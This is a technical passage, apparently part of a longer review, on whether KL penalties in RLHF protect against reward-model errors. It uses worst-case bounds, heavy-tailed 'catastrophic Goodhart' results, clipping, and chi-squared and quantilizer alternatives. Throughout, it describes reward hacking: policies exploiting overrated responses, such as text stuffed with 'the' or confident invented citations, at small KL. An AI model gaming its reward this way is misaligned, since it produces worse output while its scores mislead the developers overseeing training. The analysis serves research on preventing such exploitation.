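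Brekelmans and colleagues illustrated the adversary in a grid world where the agent earned 5 points for picking up a pill and lost 1 for stepping into water. They trained the agent with several strengths of penalty for diverging from a policy that moves in all directions equally often, then computed the worst-case reward change for every move. In the square just left of the goal, the adversary lowered the reward for moving right, toward the goal, and raised the reward for moving up or down, toward the water. A strong penalty protected against large changes but gave the agent a lower objective. Under a weak penalty, the agent took almost the same route every time and was protected only against small changes. The researchers calculated these changes from the theory and did not train the agent on a faulty reward, so the experiment illustrates the identity but does not test whether real errors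 fall inside the protected set.

### From the identity to a guarantee

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, restated the identity for language models. They studied best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and a reward model picks one, and added a KL penalty to the selection step. They point out that the method optimizes worst-case performance, assuming the reward error lies within the adversary's budget.

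That assumption fails for almost every reward model. Suppose the error X varies from one response to another but averages zero over the reference policy's responses, so the reward model is right on average. By Jensen's inequality, E_ref[exp(X/β)] is then greater than 1, which exceeds the budget. The three-summary example also exceeds it, with a value of 1.15 at β = 1.

The argument survives if the guarantee pays for the excess. The bound on E_π[Δ] in the proof did not use the budget until its last step, so it holds for any error X:

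E_π[X] ≤ β·KL(π‖π_ref) + β·log E_ref[exp(X/β)].

This is a form of the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, a standard result in probability theory. Since the true reward is V = U − X, it follows that

E_π[V] ≥ E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) − β·log E_ref[exp(X/β)].

The first two terms on the right are the RLHF objective. The last term, the error term, does not depend on the policy. Training with a KL penalty therefore maximizes a guaranteed minimum for the true reward, and the reward model's mistakes lower that minimum by a fixed amount. The error term is also the largest overestimate in Buckman and colleagues' bound, so the figures of 0.14 and 1.57 given earlier for the three summaries come from this formula.

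At β = 1, the penalized objective is 1.45 and the deduction for reward error is 0.14, so the policy's true reward must be at least 1.31. Its true reward is 1.48, and the reference policy's is 1.30. At β = 0.5, the objective rises to 1.89, but the deduction rises to 1.57, so the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.32. The true reward is 0.87. The guaranteed minimum is highest, at 1.35, when β is about 1.5. Even a developer who knew the error exactly could use this bound to guarantee an improvement of only about 0.05 over the reference policy.

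Experiments by Ichihara and colleagues give little reason to credit the worst-case theory for good results in practice. The researchers also tried a much simpler rule that regularizes by response length, and it performed as well as the earlier methods or better.

### Gaussian errors and the square-root law

The guarantee is easiest to interpret when errors follow a Gaussian distribution under the reference policy. Let the mean error be 0 and its standard deviation σ. The price is then σ²/(2β). The Donsker-Varadhan inequality holds with any positive number t in place of β, whatever value training used, so

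E_π[X] ≤ t·KL(π‖π_ref) + σ²/(2t).

The right side is smallest at t = σ/√(2·KL), which gives

E_π[X] ≤ σ·√(2·KL(π‖π_ref)).

Ziegler and colleagues set a KL target of 10 nats for cheerful text. At that KL, with σ = 0.5, reward error can account for at most 2.24 points of the policy's average score. The limit doubles when the KL quadruples.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) applies the same inequality to the reward itself. If rewards under the reference policy have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, no training method can raise the average reward by more than σ·√(2·KL), where σ now measures the spread of the reward. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) subtracts β·KL from this bound and maximizes over KL to show that the penalized objective can exceed the reference policy's average reward by at most σ²/(2β).

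Mroueh's result helps explain why reward during RLHF rises roughly with the square root of KL, which the Bayesian view left unexplained. The result is an upper bound, so it does not by itself show that training will reach it. For a Gaussian reward, however, the best policy under the penalty reaches the bound exactly, raising the average reward by σ²/β at a KL of σ²/(2β²).

Combining the two ceilings shows how little of the protection comes from the penalty in this case. Suppose the proxy reward is Gaussian with standard deviation σ_U and the error is Gaussian with standard deviation σ_X. The best policy raises the proxy reward by σ_U·√(2·KL), and at most σ_X·√(2·KL) of that is error. The true reward therefore rises by at least

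(σ_U − σ_X)·√(2·KL).

If the errors vary less than the scores do, the guaranteed gain is positive at every β and grows as the penalty weakens. If the errors vary more, the formula gives no guarantee of a gain at any β. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but whether a gain is guaranteed depends on the reward model's accuracy.

For tails somewhat heavier than a Gaussian's, Mroueh adds a term c·KL to the ceiling, where c measures the extra heaviness. If reward errors have such tails, the error can grow in proportion to KL, as the penalty does. A penalty of β·KL is sure to outgrow the error only if β is larger than c.

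Mroueh also derives an upper bound on the true reward that a policy trained on a proxy can gain, and uses it to explain why true reward falls behind when the proxy overestimates. But an upper bound on the gain can't rule out a loss. For the three summaries at β = 0.5, the bound allows a gain of up to 1.75, while the true reward falls by 0.43.

### Large errors on rare responses

Reward hacking usually involves a large error on responses that the reference policy seldom gives. Suppose the reward model overrates such responses by x points, the reference gives them with total probability p, and all other scores are correct. The price of the error is

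β·log(1 − p + p·exp(x/β)).

The reduction in the guarantee stays small until the error x approaches β·log(1/p). It is only about 0.05β when x is 3β below this threshold, and about 0.7β at the threshold. Beyond the threshold it is roughly x − β·log(1/p), so each further point of error lowers the guarantee by almost a point.

The constraint on the adversary gives the same threshold. However much the adversary raises other rewards to compensate, the term p·exp(Δ/β) alone cannot exceed 1, so the adversary can lower the rewards of these responses by at most β·log(1/p).

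For the broken summary, the threshold at β = 1 is 6.91, so an error of 5 falls below it and counts for only 0.14 against the adversary's budget. At β = 0.5, the threshold drops to 3.45. The error exceeds it by 1.55 and counts for about that much, 1.57, so no reward within the budget overrates the broken summary by 5 points at this β.

The error crosses the threshold when β falls to about 0.72. The policy's true reward is then still 1.44, well above the reference's 1.30, and it doesn't drop below the reference's until β reaches about 0.62. In this example, the guarantee weakens before the policy becomes worse than the reference, so the threshold would be a useful warning to anyone who knew the size of the error.

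For a language model, the relevant p is usually the total probability of all the responses that share a flaw. A single long response may have a tiny probability under the reference, and therefore a very high threshold. But a reward model that overrates, say, invented citations that are stated confidently will overrate a huge number of different responses containing them, and the probabilities of those responses add up.

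The thresholds for such a family are low at the values of β that Ziegler and colleagues used. If the reference shows the flaw once in a thousand responses, the threshold is 0.69 at β = 0.1 and 0.21 at β = 0.03. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person prefers a response with a lead of 0.69 points about two times in three. A modest misjudgment of a fairly rare flaw is therefore enough to reach the limit of the penalty's protection. Even for a flaw that appears once in a million responses, the threshold at β = 0.1 is only 1.38, because it depends on the logarithm of the probability.

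### What the protected set depends on

Wang and colleagues object that KL control is irrelevant if the reward is wrong, because it still maximizes a faulty proxy, only over a smaller set of policies. The duality partly answers this objection, because the resulting policy also has the best worst-case performance over a set of rewards that may include the true one. But every reward in the set is a variation on the same proxy, and the set's shape depends only on β and π_ref.

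Neither β nor π_ref contains information about where the reward is uncertain. Brekelmans and colleagues suggest that an agent can translate uncertainty about its reward into regularization. A developer can choose a larger β for a less trustworthy reward model, which enlarges the protected set, but because β is a single number, it can't represent greater doubt about some responses than others.

As a result, the adversary can choose rewards that contradict the evidence. In the three-summary example at β = 1, it lowers the good summary's reward and raises the plain one's until the two are equal, even if a thousand labelers have compared them and about 73% preferred the good one. A worst case limited to rewards that fit the data would exclude this choice. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a method with such a limit. The reward model is trained to give low scores to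 a policy that is itself trained to maximize them, but it must still predict the labelers' choices.

Hahami and colleagues restrict the adversary differently, with a KL penalty for departing from an estimated probability distribution over each response's reward. The adversary can therefore lower the reward more where that distribution is wide. They note that the coefficient on this penalty has a different role from β, which keeps the policy near the reference, and that the two need not be equal, although they set them equal for simplicity. The ordinary KL penalty has only β, so the argument that it guards against reward errors requires β to set both how close the policy stays to the reference and how far the adversary can change the reward.

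More comparisons may make the reward model more accurate and its errors less harmful, but they don't change the penalty or the set of reward errors it guards against. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats reward error and the penalty separately, splitting the gap between the measured and true objectives into error from limited samples, error from clipping the KL estimate, and error in the learned reward. The error in the learned reward reflects the shift in the policy's responses during training, and a developer has to reduce it by improving the reward model or its data.

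The worst-case view does much better than the Bayesian one on the remaining requirement, that the penalty limit the loss from an overrated response. It gives a provable minimum for the true reward under every policy, including one not fully optimized. But a developer cannot calculate that minimum without knowing E_ref[exp(X/β)], and sampling estimates it unreliably because rare, large errors dominate the average. If labelers carefully checked 500 responses from the reference policy in the three-summary example, there would be a 61% chance that none of them was the broken summary. In that case, they would estimate the error term in the minimum as zero, when it is 1.57 at β = 0.5.

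The design of a reward model does not ensure that this average, the exponential moment, is finite either. Mroueh points out that most reward models produce their score with a final linear layer, which puts no upper limit on the score, so the exponential moment is finite only if large errors are rare enough. If it is infinite, the inequality provides no guarantee.

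## The view that heavy-tailed reward errors defeat the penalty

Kwa and colleagues studied what happens when large reward errors are common enough to make the exponential moment infinite. They proved that some policies then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL, while their true reward is no higher than the reference policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people target it.

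The proof of this main result is sound, but real reward models may not make such errors, and training may not find the policies that exploit them.

### What makes a tail heavy

The tail function F̄(x) of a distribution is the probability of a value above x. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if

e^(ax) · F̄(x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every a > 0.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Power laws, the lognormal distribution and Student's t-distribution are heavy-tailed, while Gaussian and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

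A heavy-tailed distribution can have a modest mean and standard deviation. For example, the power law with F̄(x) = x^(−3) for x ≥ 1 has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. It exceeds its mean by 10 standard deviations about once in a thousand draws, whereas a Gaussian does so about once in 10^23.

For a heavy-tailed error, the average of exp(X/β) is infinite at every β, so no penalty strength restores the guarantee. The guarantee can also fail for a light-tailed error such as one with F̄(x) = exp(−x/b), where the average of exp(X/β) is finite only when β > b. At smaller β the penalized objective has no maximum, although a cap on KL would still limit the average error.

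### Large errors at almost no KL

Theorem 1 is about distributions over numbers. For any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite mean, any target M and any small ε, some distribution P has a mean above M and a KL divergence from Q below ε.

To build P, choose a constant c and a high threshold t. Raise the total probability of values above t to c/t, and scale down the probability of everything else to make room. Values above t average more than t, so giving them a probability of c/t adds at least about c to the mean. The KL is

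(c/t)·log[(c/t)/F̄(t)] + (1 − c/t)·log[(1 − c/t)/(1 − F̄(t))].

The second term vanishes as t grows. The first is at most (c/t)·log(1/F̄(t)). Because the tail is heavy, log(1/F̄(t)) is eventually less than a·t for every positive a, so the first term is eventually less than a·c. The KL therefore shrinks to zero while the mean stays at least about c higher, and c can be arbitrarily large.

Suppose reward errors under the reference policy follow the power law above, and set c = 10:

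| Threshold t | Share of responses with errors above t | Rise in mean error | KL in nats | Largest possible rise at that KL if errors were Gaussian with σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 15.0 | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

The mean rises by 15 instead of 10 because errors above t average 1.5t under this power law. With c = 1,000 and t = 10 million, the mean error rises by about 1,500 at a KL of only 0.004.

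At t = 10,000, the policy behaves like the reference 99.9% of the time. The reference gives a response with an error above 10,000 once in a trillion times, and the new policy does so once in a thousand, so the density ratio is a billion. The penalty subtracts β times the logarithm of that ratio, or 20.7β, from a reward inflated by more than 10,000 points. In the worst-case analysis, the penalty protected against errors up to about β·log(1/p) on responses with reference probability p, which is 27.6β here. Under a heavy tail, large enough errors exceed this limit at any β.

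By Theorem 2, if Q is light-tailed, a bound on KL also bounds the mean, and any rise in the mean shrinks to zero along with the KL. The Donsker-Varadhan inequality gives the same result.

Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models, whose reward depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of each complete response by a factor that depends only on its reward, then work out the next-token probabilities that produce this distribution. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so the policy's KL from the reference equals the KL between their reward distributions. If rewards under the reference are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any average reward and any positive KL, some policy achieves that reward at that KL.

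Corollary 1 combines these theorems. If the true reward is light-tailed and errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, the average proxy reward can go to infinity as KL goes to zero, while the average true reward approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's. These results do not require the errors to be independent of the true reward.

The corollary is less informative if the true reward is also heavy-tailed, because a rare, very high score might then reflect a response that really is that good. If the true reward has a heavy lower tail, so that a few responses are disastrously bad, the same construction can lower the average true reward without limit.

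"Catastrophic" here means that training brings no benefit. A policy that copies the reference 99.9% of the time is about as useful as the reference in those cases, and any further harm depends on what it does in the other 0.1%.

One objection is that a model with a limited context length can give only finitely many responses. Its rewards then have a maximum, so strictly speaking they cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues accept this, but count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it over its range.

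The example supports them, since capping every error at 100,000 reduces the rise in the third row only from 15.0 to 14.95. A finite exponential moment can also be too large to help. Suppose the reward model overrates one family of responses by 100,000 points, and the reference policy produces one of them once in a million responses. β must then be about 7,200 to contain the error. At that setting, a response that really is 10 points better than another gains only 0.14% in relative odds, so training would change almost nothing.

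### Whether training would find such a policy

The theorems prove that exploiting policies exist but don't establish that training reaches them. With heavy-tailed rewards, the penalized objective has no maximum, so the result of training depends on the path it takes. Kwa and colleagues say that KL could shrink toward zero, as in the corollary, but they think proxy reward and KL are more likely to both keep growing, which might let true reward grow too.

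Sampling is one obstacle, because a reinforcement learning algorithm learns from responses the policy gives during training. If the reference gives a response once in a trillion tries, two million samples from it have about a two-in-a-million chance of including that response. The largest error among those samples would probably be somewhat above 100. Training would reinforce the response with that error, but whether this leads to larger errors depends on whether similar responses have them.

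Kwa and colleagues used PPO to train Pythia 1B, a small open language model. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward and formed a proxy reward by adding a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. During training, they adjusted β to hold the KL near 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later it filled its responses with the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. This shows that PPO can follow a heavy-tailed error when each small step toward it raises the reward. However, the researchers chose an error that is easy to discover, and they note that clipping the reward would have prevented the outcome.

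Holding KL near a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did, doesn't remove the incentive to exploit reward errors. Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme each exploit is. They argue that once the proxy reward is large, the policy gains more of it by sacrificing quality to make the exploits more extreme than by exploiting less often. Under the power law, if a policy exploits the reward in 1% of its responses, each extra 0.1 nat of KL used on those responses multiplies the size of the errors it can reach by about 28. Few improvements in quality could raise the proxy reward as much. Kwa and colleagues think the true reward would probably end up near the reference policy's, but they don't prove it.

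Such exploits should at least be easy to notice. Training can reinforce an exploit only after sampling it, and a reward thousands of times larger than usual stands out in a log. A developer who monitors the highest rewards could stop the run or repair the reward model. This defense would be weaker if a future system could figure out how to exploit its reward without first receiving the inflated score.

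In a second experiment with artificial tails, Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against a small reward model and used a stronger reward model to stand in for the true reward. They raised the absolute value of each training score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which makes the tails heavier without changing the order of the responses. With a KL penalty at β = 1, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed.

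The transformation changes the shape of the tail and also makes the penalty much weaker relative to high scores. With β = 1 the penalty stays the same, but a score of 3 raised to the sixth power becomes 729. The experiment shows what happens when a few huge scores dominate training, but it doesn't separate the effect of heavy tails from the effect of too small a penalty.

### Light-tailed errors that are independent of true reward

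Theorem 4 is more hopeful. If the error and the true reward are both light-tailed, the true reward has no upper limit, and the proxy reward has a continuous distribution, then the true reward of the best policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero.

The formal statement leaves out a necessary condition, that the error is independent of the true reward, though Kwa and colleagues include it elsewhere in the paper. Their proof is also circular. They split the policy's responses at the median proxy reward and derive a lower bound on the average true reward that contains half of that same average. They then assume this half is infinite in the limit, which is what the theorem is supposed to establish.

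A short argument repairs the proof if the exponential moments are finite at every β. The best policy multiplies reference probabilities by exp(U/β), which equals exp(X/β)·exp(V/β). When X and V are independent, the factor containing X cancels out of the average true reward, leaving

E_π*[V] = E_ref[V·exp(V/β)] / E_ref[exp(V/β)].

As β falls, this average rises toward the highest possible true reward, or to infinity if true reward is unbounded. Gaussian tails meet the condition on the moments, but exponential tails do not. If the error has an exponential tail of scale b, no optimal policy exists once β falls to b, so the limit in the theorem is undefined.

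The error does not appear in the formula. An independent error uses up KL by moving the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates, but it does not lower true reward. The best policy is never worse than the reference at any β for which a best policy exists. The three summaries behaved differently because the only error fell on the worst one, which made error and true reward strongly dependent.

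### Selecting responses with high scores

To check that their result was not specific to KL, Kwa and colleagues also analyzed a simpler form of optimization, which samples from the reference policy and keeps only responses whose proxy reward is at least t. The outcome again depends on the tail of the error, this time under an explicit assumption of independence.

Theorem 5 gives conditions under which, with heavy-tailed errors, the average true reward of the selected responses returns to the reference policy's average as t grows. The true reward must have a finite mean and a tail lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t. The errors must also be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. When the sum of two subexponential errors is huge, the cause is almost certainly that one of them is extreme.

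The proof depends on how selection reweights responses. A response with true reward v passes the test if its error is at least t − v, so its weight is proportional to F̄(t − v), where F̄ is the tail function of the error. Under the power law with t = 100, a response with a true reward of 2 gets only 6% more weight than one with a true reward of 0, so the selected responses have almost the same mix of ordinary true rewards as the reference. A response could also pass because its true reward and error are both fairly large, or because its true reward alone is near t, but both cases are much less likely than a single extreme error.

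Theorem 6 covers errors whose tails fall faster than any exponential. In that case, if the true reward has a finite mean and no upper limit, the true reward of the selected responses goes to infinity. With Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1 and t = 10, a response with a true reward of 1 gets about 15,000 times the weight of one with a true reward of 0.

Exponential tails fall between the cases the two theorems cover. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) addresses them for best-of-N sampling, assuming a bounded true reward and independent errors. As N grows, the true reward approaches its maximum under Gaussian errors and returns to the reference average under heavy-tailed errors. Under Laplace errors, which have exponential tails on both sides, it levels off at E_ref[V·exp(V/b)] / E_ref[exp(V/b)], where b is the scale of the error.

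The true reward of the best KL-penalized policy also approaches this value as β falls to b, so under Laplace errors the two methods have the same ceiling. If true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and b is 0.5, the ceiling is 0.66, compared with an average of 0.5 under the reference policy.

The eventual decline can be hard to see. In a simulation by Kwa and colleagues with N up to 65,536, true reward rose throughout when errors were Gaussian. With lognormal or Student-t errors, it usually peaked at an N between about 100 and 1,000 and then fell, but in one of the six combinations it peaked near 100,000. Gui and colleagues tested N up to 512 and saw clear declines when errors followed t-distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, true reward only rose, although their theorem implies that it must eventually fall. Steady improvement up to some N therefore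 does not show that more optimization is safe.

### Clipping the reward

A developer can limit extreme scores by clipping the reward, which replaces every score above some maximum B with B. This makes the upper tail harmless, and the penalized objective has a best policy again. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart.

Clipping rewards at a maximum B doesn't ensure that the best policy is good. As β goes to zero, the policy spreads its probability over all responses with an original score of at least B, in proportion to their reference probabilities. This is the selection rule in Theorem 5 with threshold B. If B is far too high, the policy is hardly better than the reference. For example, if true rewards are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and independent errors follow the power law, the average true reward in this limit is 0.99 for B =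 2, 1.28 for B = 3, 0.31 for B = 10 and 0.03 for B = 100.

In the example of the three summaries, β still matters after clipping. Clipping the broken summary's score from 5 to 3 raises true reward at β = 0.5 from 0.87 to 1.73. But the broken summary still has the highest score, and at β = 0.1 the policy produces it almost every time, so true reward falls to 0.03. Clipping at 2 would prevent this at every β, because the broken summary could then score no higher than the good one. But to choose that value, the developer would have to know that no response deserves more than 2.

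Clipping can also create reward errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent rewarded by its profits. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so clipped rewards would not reflect the size of the agent's largest gains and losses. In other cases clipping is harmless, and researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

The limit has to apply to each response's score. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a bounded function to the average reward makes matters worse. Once the average is high enough, raising it further adds almost nothing to the objective, so the policy does best by keeping the average high with a few extreme responses from the heavy tail and reducing the KL nearly to zero.

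### Errors that depend on true reward

Light-tailed errors are not enough. Kwa and colleagues show this with a reward model that is right on average at every level of true reward. True rewards under the reference are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model adds a Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and makes no error otherwise. A very high score almost always comes from a mediocre response with a large error, because the errors vary more than the true rewards.

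They say that the average true reward of responses scoring above t approaches 0 as t grows, but the correct limit is 1. Among the responses with errors, those with a true reward near 1 need the smallest errors to score above t. Under a Gaussian tail, this small advantage is enough for them to make up nearly all the responses above t as t grows. The example still supports their point, because the true reward stays bounded, whereas independent errors would have let it grow without limit. But it does not show the true reward returning to the reference average.

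Moving the errors to worse responses causes an actual loss under the KL penalty too. Suppose the reward model makes errors only when the true reward is between −2 and −1, which covers about 14% of reference responses. At β = 1, the best policy has an average true reward of 0.72, compared with 1 without errors. At β = 0.5, the average falls to −0.60, below the reference average of 0, whereas an accurate reward would have raised it to 2. Every error here is light-tailed and averages zero. Weakening the penalty does harm because the reward model is least reliable on bad responses.

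Gui and colleagues prove a general version for best-of-N sampling. If errors are Gaussian but their spread depends on the true reward, the selected response's true reward approaches the level where the spread is largest as N grows. If the spread is largest for bad responses, heavy optimization does worse than choosing at random. In their simulations, this happened even with a proxy that ranked responses fairly well overall.

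This kind of dependence is plausible in real reward models, because garbled or deceptive responses differ from most of the text that labelers compared. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence probably fails in practice, and that the obvious ways of weakening the assumption make their theorems false. OpenAI researchers saw true reward fall under continued optimization, even though open reward models appear to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues use dependence to explain this, but mention that OpenAI's private reward models may instead have had heavy-tailed errors.

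### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by Llama 2 7B-chat.

They compared the scores with Gaussian and exponential distributions and also computed the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithm of the ratio of each of the highest values to a cutoff. As the number of values included changes, the estimate settles near 1 divided by the exponent for a power-law tail, but doesn't settle for a light tail. The x^(−3) example would give about 0.33.

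Pythia's scores on random tokens were close to Gaussian. Starling's scores on the text by Llama were too, and the Hill estimator never settled on a value for them. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret. They had heavier tails than a Gaussian, but the estimator stayed near 0.20 over only part of its range and fluctuated elsewhere. The text by Llama is the more relevant test because the theorems concern rewards under the reference policy, and no developer uses a reference policy that outputs random tokens.

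Random samples rarely contain extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for them with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method that repeatedly changes tokens to raise a score. The best sequence it found scored about 2.6 points above Llama's average under Starling, but Llama's probability of writing it was only about e^(−1340). A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats from Llama and raise the average score by only about 0.026 points. If rewards were Gaussian, the same KL could raise the average by more than five standard deviations.

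These results are consistent with light tails, but the evidence is limited. Sixteen thousand samples are too few to reveal much about errors that occur once in a million responses, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. The researchers also measured proxy rewards, not errors. Light-tailed proxy rewards suggest light-tailed errors, though in principle a heavy-tailed error and a heavy-tailed true reward could cancel.

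Later work has added few direct measurements. Zhang and colleagues report that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they had to create heavy tails artificially. When they trained a policy under a KL penalty to attack a reward model with arbitrary token sequences, the policy's rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a Gaussian. The reward tail therefore depends on the policy that produces the responses, and a measurement made before training may not describe the rewards that appear later.

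In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) computed a version of the Hill estimator for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses to each, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. But they had scaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and by a heavy tail they meant that many responses scored close to the maximum. A bounded reward has a finite exponential moment at every β. The measurements therefore provide no evidence of heavy-tailed errors in the sense that Kwa and colleagues use, and they do not contradict the evidence for light tails. They do show that prompts differ in how their top scores are distributed.

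A more informative test is to check whether the highest-scoring responses are good. Gui and colleagues did this for 13 reward models on five kinds of task with answers that a program can check, using 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of responses by score were correct less often than the average response, and all six involved writing code. A 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model was among the worst: picking the program it scored highest out of 32 lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points compared with choosing at random.

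The researchers then tested which measurements could predict where a smaller N would help on new data. The spread of the highest scores, which needs no correctness labels, did worse than chance. The correctness of the top-scoring responses and the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy both predicted it very well. Only nine of the 130 test cases were positive, so the comparison between these two predictors is imprecise. The top eighth of 32 responses is also far from the extremes the theorems describe. Even so, these failures appeared at an N of 32 or less, where optimization is mild and the far tail of the error hardly matters.

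## The view that KL divergence is the wrong measure of distance

Some researchers agree that a trained policy should stay near the reference but think KL is a poor measure of nearness. KL averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the policy's responses, so a policy can make some responses a billion times more likely while barely raising the KL, as long as it still gives them rarely. The policy in the power-law construction did this, and its average reward error rose by 15 at a KL of about 0.02.

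The chi-squared divergence works with the density ratio itself instead of its logarithm. Write w(y) for the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). Then

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_ref[(w − 1)²] = E_ref[w²] − 1 = E_π[w] − 1.

Some authors halve χ², but here it always means the full version. The power-law policy gives probability 0.001 to responses that have probability 10^(−12) under the reference. Its mean squared density ratio, E_ref[w²], is therefore about 0.001²/10^(−12), or one million, compared with 1 for a policy identical to the reference.

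### What each distance requires of the error

A limit on KL becomes a limit on the average error through the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, which needs a finite exponential moment. A limit on chi-squared needs only a finite second moment. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

E_π[X] − E_ref[X] = E_ref[(w − 1)(X − E_ref[X])] ≤ σ·√χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the error under the reference. For the power law σ is 0.87, so a policy with a χ² of 0.02 can raise the average error by at most 0.12, and a rise of 15 requires a χ² of at least 300.

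The KL bound for Gaussian errors was σ·√(2·KL). Replacing KL with χ²/2 gives the chi-squared bound, σ·√χ², which holds for any error with a finite variance. Chi-squared therefore protects against many heavy-tailed errors as KL does against Gaussian ones.

A cap on the density ratio asks even less. If w never exceeds C, then

E_π[X] ≤ C·E_ref[max(X, 0)],

so the reference policy's average overestimate only has to be finite. Under the power law with a cap of 1,000, the worst possible policy gives only the 0.1% of responses with the largest errors. Those errors all exceed 10 and average 15.

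If the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference's is capped at C, χ² is at most C − 1, and KL is always at most log(1 + χ²). A small KL, however, doesn't limit χ² or the ratio.

### Quantilizers and best-of-N sampling

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the AI safety institute MIRI, designed a decision rule that limits how many times more likely an action can become than it was under a reference policy. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates the rule with an agent that maximizes its stock market winnings and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, ranks the actions the reference policy might take by their proxy reward, then picks at random from the top fraction q. Each action in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The quantilizer's average harm is therefore at most 1/q times the reference policy's,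 whatever form the harm takes.

The guarantee weakens as the rule becomes more useful. When q is one in a million, a quantilizer searches about as hard as an optimizer choosing among a million options, and the cap allows a millionfold increase in harm.

Best-of-N sampling can raise a response's probability to at most N times its reference probability, because a response can win only if it appears among the N samples. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses this limit to bound the method's KL. When no two responses tie, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the exact ratio of a response's best-of-N probability to its reference probability as N·P^(N−1), where P is the share of reference responses that score no higher.

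KL and chi-squared can rank policies differently, as the distances Mroueh tabulates for best-of-N sampling show. The KL is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, and the mean squared density ratio is at most N²/(2N − 1). For N = 1,000, these bounds are 5.9 nats and 500. The power-law policy has a KL of 0.02 and a mean squared ratio of one million, so it is about 300 times closer to the reference than best-of-1,000 sampling when measured by KL. Yet their average errors under the power law are similar, at 16.5 for the power-law policy and 13.5 for best-of-1,000.

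A cap limits harm without ensuring a benefit. On some of Gui and colleagues' coding tasks, best-of-32 sampling did worse than choosing at random.

### The three summaries under a chi-squared penalty

Suppose training maximizes E[U] − β·χ²/2 instead of the usual objective. The best policy then has the density ratio

w(y) = max(0, (U(y) − λ)/β),

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The ratio grows in proportion to the score, whereas under KL it grows exponentially. For the three summaries, this makes a large difference:

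| β | Broken share, KL | True reward, KL | Broken share, χ² | True reward, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 1.48 | 0.5% | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 0.87 | 0.8% | 1.71 |
| 0.25 | 99.8% | 0.004 | 1.5% | 1.97 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.00 | 3.3% | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.00 | 30% | 1.40 |

Comparing rows is slightly unfair because chi-squared is the stricter penalty at any given β. But chi-squared still does better with the best β for each penalty. True reward reaches 1.97 under chi-squared, close to the maximum of 2, and never exceeds 1.49 under KL.

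The KL and chi-squared penalties also differ greatly on the kind of flaw that the worst-case analysis considered. Suppose one in a thousand of the reference policy's responses has a flaw, β is 0.1, and all other responses score the same. Under KL, flawed responses make up half the output once the reward model overrates them by 0.69 points. Under chi-squared, the same error raises their share to only 0.8%, and reaching half takes an error of about 50 points.

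Chi-squared is just as strict with rare responses that deserve their scores, because the divergence doesn't depend on whether the reward is correct. If the rare summary really is worth 5, the policy at β = 0.5 earns 3.40 under KL and only 1.75 under chi-squared.

### Coverage, and a penalty that outgrows the error

The best case for calling chi-squared conservative about reward comes from Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They study a policy trained on a fixed set of comparisons between responses from the reference policy. Such data may say little about responses the reference rarely gives, and they measure this with a coverage coefficient,

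C(π) = E_π[w] = 1 + χ²(π‖π_ref).

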